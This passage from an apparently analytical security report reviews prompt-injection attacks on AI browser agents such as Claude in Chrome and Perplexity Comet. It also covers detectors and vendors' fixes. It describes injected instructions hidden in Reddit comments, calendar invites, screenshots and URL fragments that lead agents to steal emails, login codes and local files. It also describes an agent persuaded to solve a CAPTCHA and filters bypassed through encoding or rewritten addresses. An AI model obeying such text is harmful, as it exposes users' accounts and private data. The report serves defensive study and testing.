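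Anthropic's current permissions guide lists "modifying permissions settings" among the actions that need explicit consent in every mode. It doesn't specify whether this includes a file's sharing settings. If it does, the rule would apply to this stage, but the extension would have to detect changes made by a script as well as those made through Drive's menus.

### Why an inbox opens other accounts

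Most online services use email to identify people who can't or don't use a password. When someone asks to reset a forgotten password, the service sends a link or code to the address on file. Some services send a link or code at every login. Both methods assume that only the account's owner can read the mailbox. An attacker who can read it in real time can request a link or code and use it before the owner notices.

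Zenity demonstrated this on three services. For Slack, the attacker requested a login with the victim's email address, and the script in her browser passed on the confirmation code. For X, the researchers used the password-reset process. For Claude.ai, the script intercepted the login link that the service sends to users. The attack didn't need a flaw in any of the three services. It worked because the victim's mailbox was no longer private, and the services rely on that privacy but can't check it.

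On the attacker's side, the researchers had a second copy of Claude in Chrome fill in Slack's login form. They also persuaded it to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated software out. Anthropic's safety page says Claude is prohibited from bypassing CAPTCHAs, so enforcing that prohibition also seems to have depended on the model.

The victim's Claude.ai account was a valuable target because it contained her past conversations, uploaded files and connections to services such as Google Calendar. It would probably be more valuable today, because saved side panel sessions could also reveal what the agent saw while browsing.

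Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, doesn't help if that proof arrives by email. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, a report on the Black Hat talk, notes that the agent could get into such accounts by waiting for the one-time code. A code from an app on the victim's phone should be much harder to steal this way, though Zenity don't report testing one. Anthropic now offers a 1Password integration that fills in logins without showing Claude the password or one-time code. This protects credentials kept in the password manager, but Claude could still read a reset code in the inbox.

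Press reports add little independent evidence. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* follows Zenity's own account closely. SC Media reports that the researchers also made Claude send phishing emails, which Zenity doesn't describe in its main write-up. It also says the agent added files to the victim's Drive, whereas Zenity describes the agent sharing files already there. Neither outlet says it repeated the attack.

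### Approving a plan, a website or an action

The extension has used three kinds of approval step, covering a whole plan, a website or a single action, and each offers different protection.

The user approves a plan once for the entire task. This reduces interruptions, but the user has to decide before the agent has done anything.

Approving a website lets the agent take many actions there, sometimes in later tasks too. This works poorly for a mailbox, where strangers can put text next to the user's private messages. A check on which sites the agent visited could have stopped the move to Drive, but not the theft of the Gmail messages, because the theft began on the one site that the agent needed for the summary.

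Approving each action separately is the most precise method and the most tiring, and it doesn't always give the user a meaningful choice. A click on "Archive" is easy to judge, but running a script also counts as one action, even though it can do as much as thousands of clicks. Most users couldn't tell from reading the code whether it was safe.

Vardanyan and Zenity Labs had both warned of approval fatigue, in which people who have allowed many harmless steps are unlikely to check the next one carefully. Zenity gave no figures for how often this happens. When Anthropic announced the pilot, Willison (2025) thought the company had been more open about the risks than anyone else, but he didn't think it reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good security decisions about browser agents. His objection would apply even to users who read every request.

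Anthropic has several times changed what it asks users to approve. Its pilot used site permissions and action confirmations. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic introduced plans, saying in its release notes that users could approve a plan and let Claude complete the whole workflow without asking again. Zenity reported its first attack about a month later.

### Two reports to Anthropic

Zenity Labs submitted both its reports through HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports of security flaws. The first, submitted on 27 December 2025, described how an injected instruction could lead to universal cross-site scripting. The second, submitted on 12 January 2026, extended the attack to account takeover. HackerOne closed the second report the next day as a duplicate of the first.

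On 27 January, the first report was itself closed as "informative", which generally means that a report is useful but doesn't require a fix. The same day, Anthropic told Zenity that the second report was ineligible for its Vulnerability Disclosure Program.

The second report showed much more serious harm than the first, but by Zenity's record it never got its own assessment. Treating it as a duplicate makes some sense if both attacks exploited the same weakness. Only Zenity's side of this exchange is public, and it doesn't include Anthropic's reasons. Disclosure programmes often exclude prompt injection because they are set up to handle coding errors, and a company can exclude it while still working on the problem elsewhere.

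CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five vendors Zenity contacted described the behaviour as intended. The article doesn't identify them, so we don't know whether Anthropic gave that answer. If it did, the two companies would agree on much of the diagnosis, since Zenity also says the cause isn't a single bug, but they would disagree about whether Anthropic should change the design.

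In August, Zenity wrote that the risks "persist to this day", and SecurityWeek described the findings as unpatched. The claim that the attack still worked then relies on Zenity's own statement, and Zenity had a commercial reason to publicise the findings. In its account of the conference, Zenity (2026) promotes its security products alongside the research and says it announced $125 million in new funding the same week.

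### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic made the extension generally available on 26 August, three weeks after the talk. The announcement doesn't mention Zenity's reports, but it describes an action classifier that also changed the choice of permission modes.

| Current mode | Name during Zenity's tests | What the user approves | Automatic check on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | A plan in the classic side panel; single actions or a whole website in the Cowork panel | None described |
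| Automatically approve | Did not exist | Only what the check refers to the user, plus certain sensitive actions | A classifier reviews each action |
| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | Nothing, according to the description of the mode | None |

The Cowork panel starts in "Automatically approve", so most of its users will see fewer approval requests than someone using "Ask before acting" did in December. If the classifier keeps blocking the agent, the extension goes back to asking about each step. People who choose manual approval in the Cowork panel may see more requests than before, because the panel doesn't give them a plan to approve at the start. They can reduce the number by allowing everything on a site, but then they no longer approve single actions there.

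The permissions guide says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in "Skip all approvals" mode, but also that entering sensitive information and granting authorisations require explicit permission in every mode. It doesn't explain how both can be true, or whether code enforces the exceptions.

Anthropic has also improved its injection detectors. When one finds a likely attack, it warns Claude to be suspicious of the content and, if necessary, to check with the user. Anthropic first deployed these detectors with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so an early version may have been running when Zenity attacked the extension. In Anthropic's later tests, the November detectors reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

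The classifier looks like the more useful addition against Zenity's attack chain, because opening Google Drive has no obvious connection with a request to summarise an inbox. The theft from Gmail is a harder case because the agent has a good reason to be in Gmail. In its announcement, Anthropic gives opening a website and typing into a page as examples of what the classifier reviews, but doesn't explain how it assesses JavaScript, which carried out most of Zenity's attack.

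Anthropic's safety page still warns that a successful injection could lead to data theft, and strongly advises against using the extension with work accounts that hold sensitive company data. Yet the August announcement promotes it for internal dashboards and vendor portals, which often hold such data. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026), Stav Cohen, who leads Zenity's AI security research, tells users to assume that an attacker will take over the agent and to keep their main mailbox out of its reach. Withholding the mailbox would have stopped this attack chain at the start, but users could then not ask the agent to summarise that inbox.

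As of early October 2026, neither company appears to have published a retest of the chain against the new defaults. Anthropic's new tests show that it has strengthened its defences in general, but not whether the attack Zenity reported would still work.

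## Trail of Bits' audit of Perplexity Comet before its launch

Perplexity commissioned Trail of Bits to audit Comet in April 2025, about three months before the browser's first release. That release reached only a limited audience, according to BetaNews' *Perplexity releases AI web browser, Comet, for free; security warnings follow*. Trail of Bits published its account of the audit on 20 February 2026.

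The auditors found four ways to mislead Comet's assistant and built five working attacks from them. In all five, a user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant took emails from the user's Gmail account and sent them to the attacker's server.

### How TRAIL works

The auditors planned their attacks with TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle), the firm's own threat-modelling process. Trail of Bits (2025) says TRAIL began as an extension of Mozilla's Rapid Risk Assessment, which covers one component at a time. The firm wanted to cover whole systems because some weaknesses arise only from the way components interact.

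The analysts first list every component in scope, with the client's help. They draw a trust boundary wherever a security control separates two components or should separate them, so that they also record missing controls. Components behind the same boundaries form a trust zone. The analysts then list the threat actors, meaning the people inside or outside the system who might misuse it, and match each actor with the connections that actor could exploit. Trail of Bits calls each match a threat actor path. Much of the discussion with the client is informal, but the firm works through the paths one by one to avoid missing any.

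The analysts use the paths to write threat scenarios, each describing how an adversary could exploit a single connection that crosses a trust boundary. A lightweight engagement produces a handful of scenarios and some general recommendations. In a comprehensive one, the analysts also combine scenarios, investigate further and write findings, each with a severity, an estimate of how hard the attack would be, a short-term fix and a long-term fix. When the firm examined Linkerd, a tool for managing traffic between services, it found, among other things, that a dashboard had no access controls, so anyone who found its network address could study the system behind it. The public account of the Comet audit doesn't say which kind of engagement Perplexity bought.

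### Two zones and the tools between them

Trail of Bits divided Comet into two zones. The user's machine holds browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers run the chat and agent sessions. The AI model is on the server side, as Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet* also found by reverse-engineering the product from outside. The model therefore needs tools to reach anything in the browser. Trail of Bits names three kinds, which fetch the content of a URL, control the browser and search the browsing history.

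An attack has to use these tools to cross between the zones several times. The table reconstructs the crossings from the published exploits.

| Stage | Direction | What crosses | Ordinary use of the same connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the page | User's machine to Perplexity's servers | The page's text, with the attacker's instructions in it | Summarising an article |
| Opening the mailbox | Servers to user's machine | A command to open an address that leads to Gmail | Following a link to the rest of an article |
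| Reading the mailbox | User's machine to servers | The user's emails | Answering a question about her email |
| Sending the emails out | Servers to user's machine, then to the attacker's site | A command to submit a form or open an address, with the emails included | Filling in a form |

An analyst could find this attack route on the diagram without writing any hostile text. The private data is on the user's machine, and the tools can send it elsewhere. The model on the server chooses when to use the tools, and anyone who writes a web page can influence that choice through the page-reading tool. The diagram shows no check that would stop the model from opening one site because of text on another.

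No single crossing looks suspicious, though, because every connection here has a good reason to exist. Each TRAIL scenario covers one connection, so the danger appears only when the analyst considers the connections together at the findings stage. The diagram also can't show whether the model would obey the attacker's text.

The two-zone model is coarse because it puts the hostile page and the mailbox in the same zone, since both are open in the browser on the user's machine, even though the same-origin policy separates them. The firm's later general model of agentic browsers has four zones. Two zones were still enough to find this route, because the emails had to pass through Perplexity's servers on their way out.

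In most of the exploits, an address on the attacker's own site redirected the browser to Gmail. A check that approved the original address without looking at the page that finally loaded would have let the agent reach Gmail.

None of the five exploits used the history-search tool. The diagram suggests that an attacker could take browsing history by much the same route, though the public account reports no test of this. A list of visited addresses can reveal a medical condition or a job search.

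### Four kinds of confusion

Trail of Bits sorted its techniques into four classes. Each relies on a different mistake by the agent.

Summarisation instructions are text on a page that claims to explain how to summarise it. When the user asks for a summary, the agent mistakes the attacker's directions for part of the task. A direction to continue at another URL is somewhat plausible, since long articles are often split that way. Three of the five exploits used this technique.

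Two exploits relied on fake security mechanisms, which present the theft as a check that the agent has to pass before it can continue. Real websites often use such checks, and the agent treated the page's demand as a rule that applied to it. It was more likely to follow instructions presented as a safety measure, so a model's tendency to comply with security measures can work against the user.

Two exploits used fake system instructions, made to look as if they came from the product's developer, and one used a fake user request, made to look as if it came from the user. Both techniques take advantage of the fact that the model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens. In the exploit with the fake user request, one page falsely stated that the user had authorised the agent to share personal information with the attacker's site, and a second page relied on that permission. This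 worked because the agent carried the false permission from one page to the next. Trail of Bits compares it to privilege escalation, in which an intruder uses limited access to gain more.

Better labelling would help against only some of these attacks. If the model could reliably identify who wrote each piece of text, fake system instructions and fake user requests would fail, because they depend on a false identity. Summarisation instructions and fake security checks might still succeed. An agent can correctly attribute "the article continues here" to a stranger and still follow the link, as a person would.

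Three of the exploits combined two classes. Trail of Bits says combinations were particularly effective but gives no success rates for the classes, either alone or combined.

### A result that depended on the wording

In one exploit, the page displayed a false system warning. The auditors had accidentally made a few small mistakes in its text, and the attack worked. When they corrected the mistakes, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it.

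Trail of Bits concludes that the mistakes were necessary for the attack to succeed. That may be right, but the firm doesn't report how many times its auditors ran each version. If they ran each one only once, the success and the later refusal could be partly luck.

Whatever the explanation, a tester who tried only the corrected text would have reported that Comet resisted this attack. A retest after a fix could mislead in the same way if it used only the original text. A useful retest would run many variants many times. It would also check whether the agent can still open Gmail at all while summarising an unrelated page, since a limit in code should block that action however the attacker phrases the request.

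The threat model and the results of the test attacks also go out of date at different speeds. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) warns that a threat model records only the risks present at the time of assessment. It tells clients to update the model when a change adds a component, trust zone, threat actor or connection between zones. If Perplexity replaced the language model behind Comet with a newer one, it would add none of these and the threat model would still be accurate, but the same attacks could have completely different results. Developers therefore need to repeat the attacks more often than they update the threat model.

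### The five recommendations against the findings

Trail of Bits ends with five recommendations for companies that build AI into their products. The findings support some of them better than others.

Trail of Bits first advises developers to map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment, using a threat model that covers risks specific to AI. The audit illustrates the benefit, because Perplexity learned of a route to its users' mailboxes before it released the browser. Trail of Bits also has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells this kind of work. The firm recommends starting "from day one", but by April 2025 Comet already had a working assistant to attack, and changing the design would have taken more work than it would have earlier.

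The second recommendation is to treat system prompts, user input and external content as separate levels of trust, with different rules for each. This directly addresses fake system instructions and fake user requests, but for the reasons above it helps less with the other two classes. It is also hard to implement because the model may not process text according to its label. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib later found no such boundary in the released Comet when a user asked for a summary.

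Third, Trail of Bits suggests regular red-teaming, using a library of injection techniques run against the product. The accident with the wording shows why testing has to be repeated, but also the weakness of a fixed library. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 1,024 tasks with seven AI models. Injections taken mostly from real websites and replayed unchanged succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. An automated attacker then revised each injection in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all. Success rose to 30.66% against the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 5, and 95.41% against the least resistant, Kimi K2. The models were in a test environment without a browser product's other defences, so the figures don't describe Comet. But a company that only replayed its library could easily overestimate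 its product's safety by a wide margin.

The fourth recommendation, least privilege, fits the findings best: give an agent only the access its job requires. Summarising the page on screen doesn't require Gmail, and if code had kept the agent on that page, all five exploits would have failed regardless of their wording. But Trail of Bits phrases the advice for whole products, telling developers not to provide email or web access if the AI doesn't need it, and Comet needs both for some tasks. The limit would have to change with each request, as it does in Google's published design for Chrome, and Comet would have to ask before following an article onto a second site. Even this would not have protected Zenity's test victim, who asked for a summary of emails, because that task requires email access.

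Finally, Trail of Bits advises developers to validate, sanitise and monitor what the AI reads, as they would any other untrusted input. This is sensible as an extra layer, but the comparison with ordinary input is weak. A browser agent can't reject every instruction the way a web form rejects letters in a date field, because recipes, manuals and help pages are mostly instructions. Filtering therefore relies on guessing which instructions are malicious. Vardanyan argues that such detection makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate that type of attack.

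### BrowseSafe, Perplexity's detector

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says in Trail of Bits' account that the firm helped Perplexity "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits refers readers to a Perplexity blog post and a research paper for details of Perplexity's response. The paper, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), which Polley co-wrote, appeared in November, after Comet's release. It describes a detector of the kind the fifth recommendation calls for, but doesn't establish what Perplexity changed between April and July.

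BrowseSafe uses a separate AI model to scan what the agent's tools return for injected instructions. Developers mark each tool that could return untrusted content, such as one that reads web pages, emails, calendar entries or uploaded files, and the model scans the result whenever the agent uses a marked tool. It scans the raw content and ignores other models' summaries, which the attacker may already have influenced. The software splits long pages into chunks and scans them at the same time. If one chunk looks malicious, it rejects the whole page and instead gives the agent a short notice that omits the details of the attack.

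Replacing the page is a stronger response than warning the agent about it, as Anthropic's detectors do with Claude. Chen and colleagues found that in 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified that injection as an attack in a separate test. Recognising an attack evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore it while working on a task. This is only indirect evidence about warnings, which the test didn't examine. The timing of BrowseSafe's scan is not entirely clear. Zhang and colleagues say that it comes before the agent receives the content, but also that it runs while the agent's model is planning its next step.

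To train and test the detector, the researchers built a benchmark of 14,719 web pages, about half of them with attacks. They based the pages on 100,000 anonymised tool results from a browser agent with millions of users, then generated the attacks with software. They also added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, because real pages often contain them. Averaged over more than 20 detection models, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on attack pages and on harmless pages) fell from about 90% without these features to about 81% with three of them.

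| Detector | Attack pages caught | Flagged pages that were attacks | F1 score | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 97.8% | 0.904 | Under 1 second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning setting | 80.1% | 93.5% | 0.863 | 23 to 36 seconds across settings |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning setting | 79.2% | 93.0% | 0.855 | About 2 seconds |

The F1 score combines the two percentages beside it, and a perfect score is 1. BrowseSafe came first, though it missed about one attack in six. Its speed also makes it much more practical than a large general model. But Zhang and colleagues had trained it on pages from the same benchmark, and they acknowledge that most of its rivals would do as well or better with the same training.

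Its F1 score was 0.935 on websites the researchers had kept out of the training data, slightly above the normal result. The score fell to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and to 0.788 when attacks appeared in unfamiliar positions on the page. The detectors as a group were better at finding instructions hidden in a page's code than instructions worked into its visible paragraphs, so the hidden text used in the best-known demonstrations may be easier to detect.

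False alarms are a bigger problem than one would expect from the 97.8%. The researchers set BrowseSafe to wrongly flag about 1% of harmless pages, and note that a complex task can take dozens or even hundreds of tool calls. If each scan had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a task with 50 scans would have about a 40% chance of at least one. A looser setting would catch more attacks but interrupt more users. Attacks are rare on the real web, so a much larger share of flagged pages would be harmless there than in testing.

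Data from Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, give some idea of how common false alarms are. They started with about 603,000 pages that a deployed browser agent's classifier had flagged over roughly a year, and added others that matched simple text patterns. A panel of three AI models confirmed an injection in only 58,036 of all these pages, so at most about one in ten of the flagged pages contained a confirmed attack. The panel may have been too strict, and the classifier may not have been BrowseSafe, but anyone using such a detector to block pages would have to plan for many mistaken blocks.

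BrowseSafe also scans only the content going into the model. In the Gmail attack, it has a good chance of stopping the hostile page from reaching the model. If it misses that page, it next scans the user's real inbox, which contains nothing malicious. The model then sends the emails out in a command, which BrowseSafe doesn't scan. Zhang and colleagues leave commands to a separate mechanism. They also leave out attacks hidden in images.

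Independent testing is scarce. Lasso, a security vendor, told eSecurity Planet that it got past the detector in 36% of its attempts within hours, using standard techniques (*Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*). Lasso competes for the same customers' attention, but its figure is roughly in line with the paper's own results on unfamiliar attacks.

Perplexity's researchers have since addressed two of the limits. The 2026 benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of attacked pages and their clean copies, and 32,187 of the pairs use injections that appeared on live websites. It also includes a screenshot detector, which scored 0.933 and wrongly flagged 6.08% of clean pages. The new text detector is smaller than BrowseSafe and scored between 0.930 and 0.983, depending on the page's input format. The researchers again trained both detectors on part of the benchmark they used to test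 them.

### What the auditors could see, and what they have published

An outside researcher can run Comet on her own computer and watch what it does, but the model and much of the agent's logic run on Perplexity's servers. Zenity Labs had to infer the architecture from the parts they could reach, whereas an auditor working for Perplexity can ask the company how it works. Trail of Bits normally reads the client's documentation and talks to its developers at length, partly to uncover assumptions that nobody has written down. For example, a developer might assume that the agent only opens addresses the user would recognise. An outsider can show that such an assumption is false but may never learn that the company relied on it.

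The auditors also worked before launch, when Perplexity could still change the design without taking anything away from users. But the audit therefore describes a version that was never released, which is a drawback for readers.

The public account omits much of what a reader needs to judge the results, including which model Comet used at the time, how often each exploit worked, how many attempts failed, how severe the findings were, and whether the audit found problems other than prompt injection. Perplexity may have all of this in a longer report, since a comprehensive TRAIL engagement produces most of it.

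Trail of Bits also doesn't say what Perplexity did about each of the four classes, or whether the auditors retested their exploits afterwards. Polley's statement that Perplexity closed the gaps is a client's endorsement on Trail of Bits' website, and Trail of Bits doesn't confirm it. The statement could be true of these five exploits even though Brave's researchers misled the released browser that summer with their own pages.

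## Outside tests of Comet: pages, images, links and local files

Outside researchers began reporting flaws in Comet within weeks of its release in July 2025. Brave filed a report on 25 July, and Cato Networks, a network security company, filed another five days later. By early November, LayerX, Zenity and SquareX, which also sell security products, had reported flaws too. These tests provided most of the public information about Comet's security at the time. The AI Agent Index, hosted at MIT, records the findings of Brave and SquareX but lists no third-party tests or audits of Comet. Trail of Bits had audited Comet before its launch but did not describe the audit until February 2026.

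### A comment on a public page

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib found the first flaw while comparing Comet with the agent that Brave was developing. They put their instructions in a Reddit comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag. A user then opened the post and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page.

Comet opened the user's Perplexity account page and read her email address. It used the address to start a new login, which made Perplexity email her a one-time code. It then opened Gmail, where she was already logged in, read the code, and posted it with the address as a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker only had to read the reply to take over her Perplexity account. Zenity later used emailed codes in much the same way against Claude in Chrome.

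The attacker didn't need his own website, so a warning about suspicious sites would not have helped. Blocking data sent to unknown servers would not have helped either, because Comet sent the code through Reddit, the site the user had asked about. As with the exploits in Trail of Bits' audit, a hard-coded rule against opening Gmail during a page summary would have stopped the attack.

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend that browsers label page content as untrusted, check each proposed action against the user's request, and ask the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email. They also recommend separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that a user who only wants a summary can't end up with an agent that can access her mailbox. This separation looks like the strongest measure because it doesn't depend on a model judging text correctly. Brave was still building its own agent,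 so nobody could yet check how well it followed this advice.

Whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw was disputed. Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July and made a first fix that day, but Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. Brave's tests on 13 August suggested that the flaw was patched, and Brave published its findings a week later. It then added an update saying that further tests had shown Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here", and that Brave had reported the problem again.

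The two sides could easily mean different things by a fix. Brave's test of 13 August showed that certain attacks no longer worked, but its update concerned a whole kind of attack, which tests can't rule out, however many are passed. Brave gave no details of the later tests, so readers can't tell how much of the problem remained.

### Faint text in a screenshot

Comet also lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack through this feature that Brave reported on 1 October 2025. They wrote instructions in pale blue on a yellow background, which a person would probably not notice. When the user took a screenshot and asked a question, Comet extracted the text and followed the instructions.

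A filter that scans only the page's text would miss this attack, because the words exist only as pixels in an image. The researchers suspect that Comet used text-recognition software but couldn't confirm it, since Comet's code isn't public. If they are right, Comet could have run the extracted text through the same filter as the page's other text. If the model instead read the image directly, there would have been no extracted text to filter, and Perplexity would have needed a detector that works on images, such as the one its own researchers published in 2026.

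This attack requires more of the victim than the Reddit one did, because she has to take a screenshot of the right part of the page. With Fellou, another agentic browser that Brave tested, the user only had to ask the browser to go to a hostile page. Fellou then sent the page's visible text to its model without being asked for a summary.

Brave published the screenshot attack on 21 October, less than three weeks after reporting it. Brave's timeline shows no reply or fix from Perplexity by then. In its written account, Brave says only that the injected commands made Comet misuse its browser tools. This is weaker evidence of harm than the Reddit demonstration, which yielded a usable login code.

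### A question already written into the link

Perplexity lets a link open a conversation with the question already filled in. The question goes in the query string, the part of a web address that passes values to a website. In an attack called CometJacking, LayerX put instructions there. When the victim clicked the link, Comet followed the instructions as if the victim had typed them.

The text in the link reached Comet by a route meant for requests, unlike the Reddit comment in Brave's attack, which was page content that Comet wrongly treated as a request. Labelling page content as untrusted therefore wouldn't stop the link attack. Comet could instead show the user the prepared question and wait for her to send it, which would add one click.

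The link also contained an instruction to consult the assistant's memory and connected services instead of searching the web. These services could include Gmail and Google Calendar, and because they were already connected, the attacker did not need the victim's passwords. LayerX reports that one test copied the victim's email messages and another took calendar invitations. How much data an attacker could normally reach is less clear. LayerX's summary describes the exposed data as material the assistant had already handled, such as an email it had helped rewrite, but its account of the email test says the assistant copied all messages. Someone who had connected Gmail but never used Comet for email would be much safer if only previously handled material was exposed.

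Perplexity had a check to stop the assistant from sending out sensitive data, but LayerX got past it by having the assistant convert the data into a standard encoding first. The check apparently looked for data in a recognisable form, and software can rewrite data in many forms. A limit on where the assistant may send data would be harder to get around, because it doesn't depend on what the data looks like.

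LayerX reported the attack on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". The Hacker News' *CometJacking* (2025) covered the findings in October and repeated that classification, but included no further explanation from Perplexity. LayerX says it had shown that a click could send a user's email to a stranger, so Perplexity's reply is hard to accept without one.

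### What comes after the "#"

Some web addresses end with a "#" followed by more text, called the fragment, which was originally meant to mark a place on a page. When a user follows a link ending in "#History" to an encyclopaedia article, the browser requests the article using only the part of the address before the "#", then scrolls to the History section once the article arrives. The browser has no reason to send the fragment to the server, because the article is the same whichever section the user wants to see.

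The text after the "#" in a web address can also be a whole paragraph of instructions. Browsers don't send this text to the server, so the website loads as usual and its log shows an ordinary visit. F5's *HashJack attack targets AI browsers and agentic AI systems* notes that firewalls protecting the site miss the text for the same reason. But the assistants in Comet, Edge and Chrome received the full address as background for the user's next question. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, used this to attack all three and called the technique HashJack.

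An attacker can therefore exploit people's trust in any website without compromising the site itself. For example, the victim sees her bank's real page at its real address, but the assistant beside the page gives her the attacker's phone number as the bank's support line.

Simonovich's claim that fragments never leave the browser is true only of the request to the website. Comet's model runs on Perplexity's servers, so the fragment has to travel there with the rest of the model's input, and Perplexity could remove it on the way. This makes HashJack easier to fix than an attack in page text, which the agent has to read to do its job. Removing every fragment would also discard some useful information, because sites such as Gmail use fragments to record which folder is open.

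Simonovich tested six kinds of attack on demonstration pages: false support numbers, data theft, invented financial news, instructions for installing malware, wrong drug doses, and links to fake login pages. In each case, the user opened the link and then asked the assistant an ordinary question. Comet was the only product that sent data to the attacker by itself. When a user on a mock bank page asked about a loan, Comet loaded the attacker's web address in the background with the user's account details attached.

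| Product tested | False text in the answer | Links planted by the attacker | Data sent automatically | Outcome by 25 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Yes | Appeared as normal links | Yes | Final fix on 18 November |
| Copilot in Edge | Yes | Edge asked for confirmation before opening them | Not observed | Microsoft reported a fix on 27 October |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Chrome often turned them into Google searches | Not observed | Google closed the report as intended behaviour |

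The same prompts failed against Claude in Chrome and Atlas, but Simonovich doesn't explain why. Those products may have left the fragment out of the model's input, or their models may have received the text and ignored it. Only leaving it out would be a hard boundary. He also doesn't report the number of attempts for any product.

Microsoft said it had fixed the reported variant and looked for similar ones. Google rated the issue as low severity. That rating is easier to defend for a product that can only produce text, like the tested version of Gemini in Chrome, but text that gives a wrong drug dose can still do serious harm. Google has since given Gemini in Chrome the ability to act on pages, and these results don't show how the newer agent treats a fragment.

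Perplexity's handling of Simonovich's report casts some doubt on its answer to LayerX. Bugcrowd, the platform that takes in security reports for Perplexity, first closed his report on 19 August as "Not Applicable" because it could not identify a security impact. He sent more examples and Bugcrowd reopened the case, but nothing happened until 10 October, when Perplexity admitted that it had mishandled the report and the case received the highest severity rating. Perplexity rejected LayerX's report during the same period and on the same grounds. LayerX's report may have been weaker, but Perplexity was evidently turning away serious reports at the time.

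### A calendar invitation and the files on the computer

Zenity reported its first attack on Comet on 22 October 2025. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how the researchers set up two Google accounts, one for an attacker and one for a victim. The attacker sent the victim a job interview invitation. It had plausible names and an agenda at the top, and instructions for the agent far below, where few people would scroll.

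The victim asked Comet to accept the meeting. Comet read the whole invitation and followed it to a website run by the researchers, where further instructions led it to the files on the victim's computer. It searched the folders, opened a file of dummy passwords, and loaded a page on the researchers' server whose address included the file's contents.

Browsers have long been able to display files stored on the computer, which is usually harmless because the user has to ask for the file and only she sees it. Before the attack, the researchers confirmed that Comet would also open local files when its user asked. The browser had no rule in code to distinguish her request from one in a stranger's invitation. Comet's model had to decide, so the separation between the web and the victim's computer depended on the model's judgement.

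Using a second website also let the attacker change the instructions about files after sending the invitation. The invitation only had to get Comet to the site, so a scanner that checked calendar entries would not have found those instructions.

Zenity calls this attack zero-click too. In one version, Comet warned the victim only after the data had leaked. In another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning. The researchers revised their text against their own test account as often as they liked. They say the final invitation worked reliably with many different requests, but they don't give a success rate. The claim is plausible, given how much repeated revision helped the automated attacker that Chen and colleagues tested, but it rests on Zenity's own report.

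### Intent collision

Zenity attributes the attack to what it calls "intent collision," in which the agent merges the user's harmless request with an attacker's instructions into a single plan and cannot reliably tell which parts came from whom.

In this case the user wanted to accept a meeting and the attacker wanted a password file. The model would probably have recognised a blunt instruction to find and send passwords as suspicious. The attacker instead described opening links and files as part of accepting the meeting. Comet's plan therefore had that single goal, and each step seemed to serve it, so there was no obvious conflict between the user's request and the attacker's.

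This is a type of indirect prompt injection and closely resembles the false summarisation instructions in Trail of Bits' audit, but the new term is useful for thinking about defences. If the model that reads the invitation also checks whether opening a file is part of the task, it will base its answer on the merged plan. A separate check that never sees the invitation, like the one in Google's design for Chrome, should do better, because accepting a meeting doesn't normally involve opening a folder of private documents. Zenity's attack on Comet doesn't test such a check.

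### Two patches and two bypasses

Bugcrowd raised the report to its highest severity on 21 November 2025, and Perplexity told Zenity on 4 December that it was working on a fix. Perplexity released its first patch on 23 January 2026. Four days later, Zenity confirmed that the patch had closed the original route but found that Comet would still open local files if their address was written in a different form. Perplexity released a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity extended its usual 90-day disclosure period to give Perplexity more time, and published its findings on 3 March.

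Perplexity's patch added a hard-coded rule that stops the agent from opening local files, whatever its instructions, though users can still open them. Perplexity also added a soft guardrail by making the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. Zenity praised the hard-coded rule because it treats the agent as untrusted.

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of its attacks on five browser agents, describes a second bypass of the block that also relied on changing how the address was written. It gives no date for this bypass and mentions no fix. Zenity's March account mentions only the first bypass, so the second probably came afterwards. If so, the confirmation of 13 February was accurate for the routes Zenity had tried by then, but it doesn't establish that local files are out of reach now.

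Perplexity wanted to remove the agent's ability to read local files, but the bypasses suggest that it instead built a filter that looked for certain addresses. A browser may accept several forms of address for the same file, so an attacker can get past such a filter by using any form the developer forgot to include.

Perplexity could reverse the rule and let the agent open only ordinary web pages, so that an unfamiliar form of address is blocked by default. It could also check what the browser is about to load instead of how the address is written. A stricter method is to run the agent's tabs in a process that the operating system doesn't allow to read the user's files, so that the form of the address makes no difference. Any of these would stop Comet from working with local files, but Perplexity had already accepted that limitation when it announced the block.

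Removing the capability completely would not stop the agent from following a stranger's instructions. When Zenity published the attack, it said Perplexity had "addressed the underlying browser-side agent execution issue", but Zenity wrote in a later overview that each fix closed the disclosed route and left the underlying behaviour unchanged. The later description fits the evidence better, because the same kind of invitation also worked against a target unrelated to local files.

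### An unlocked password manager

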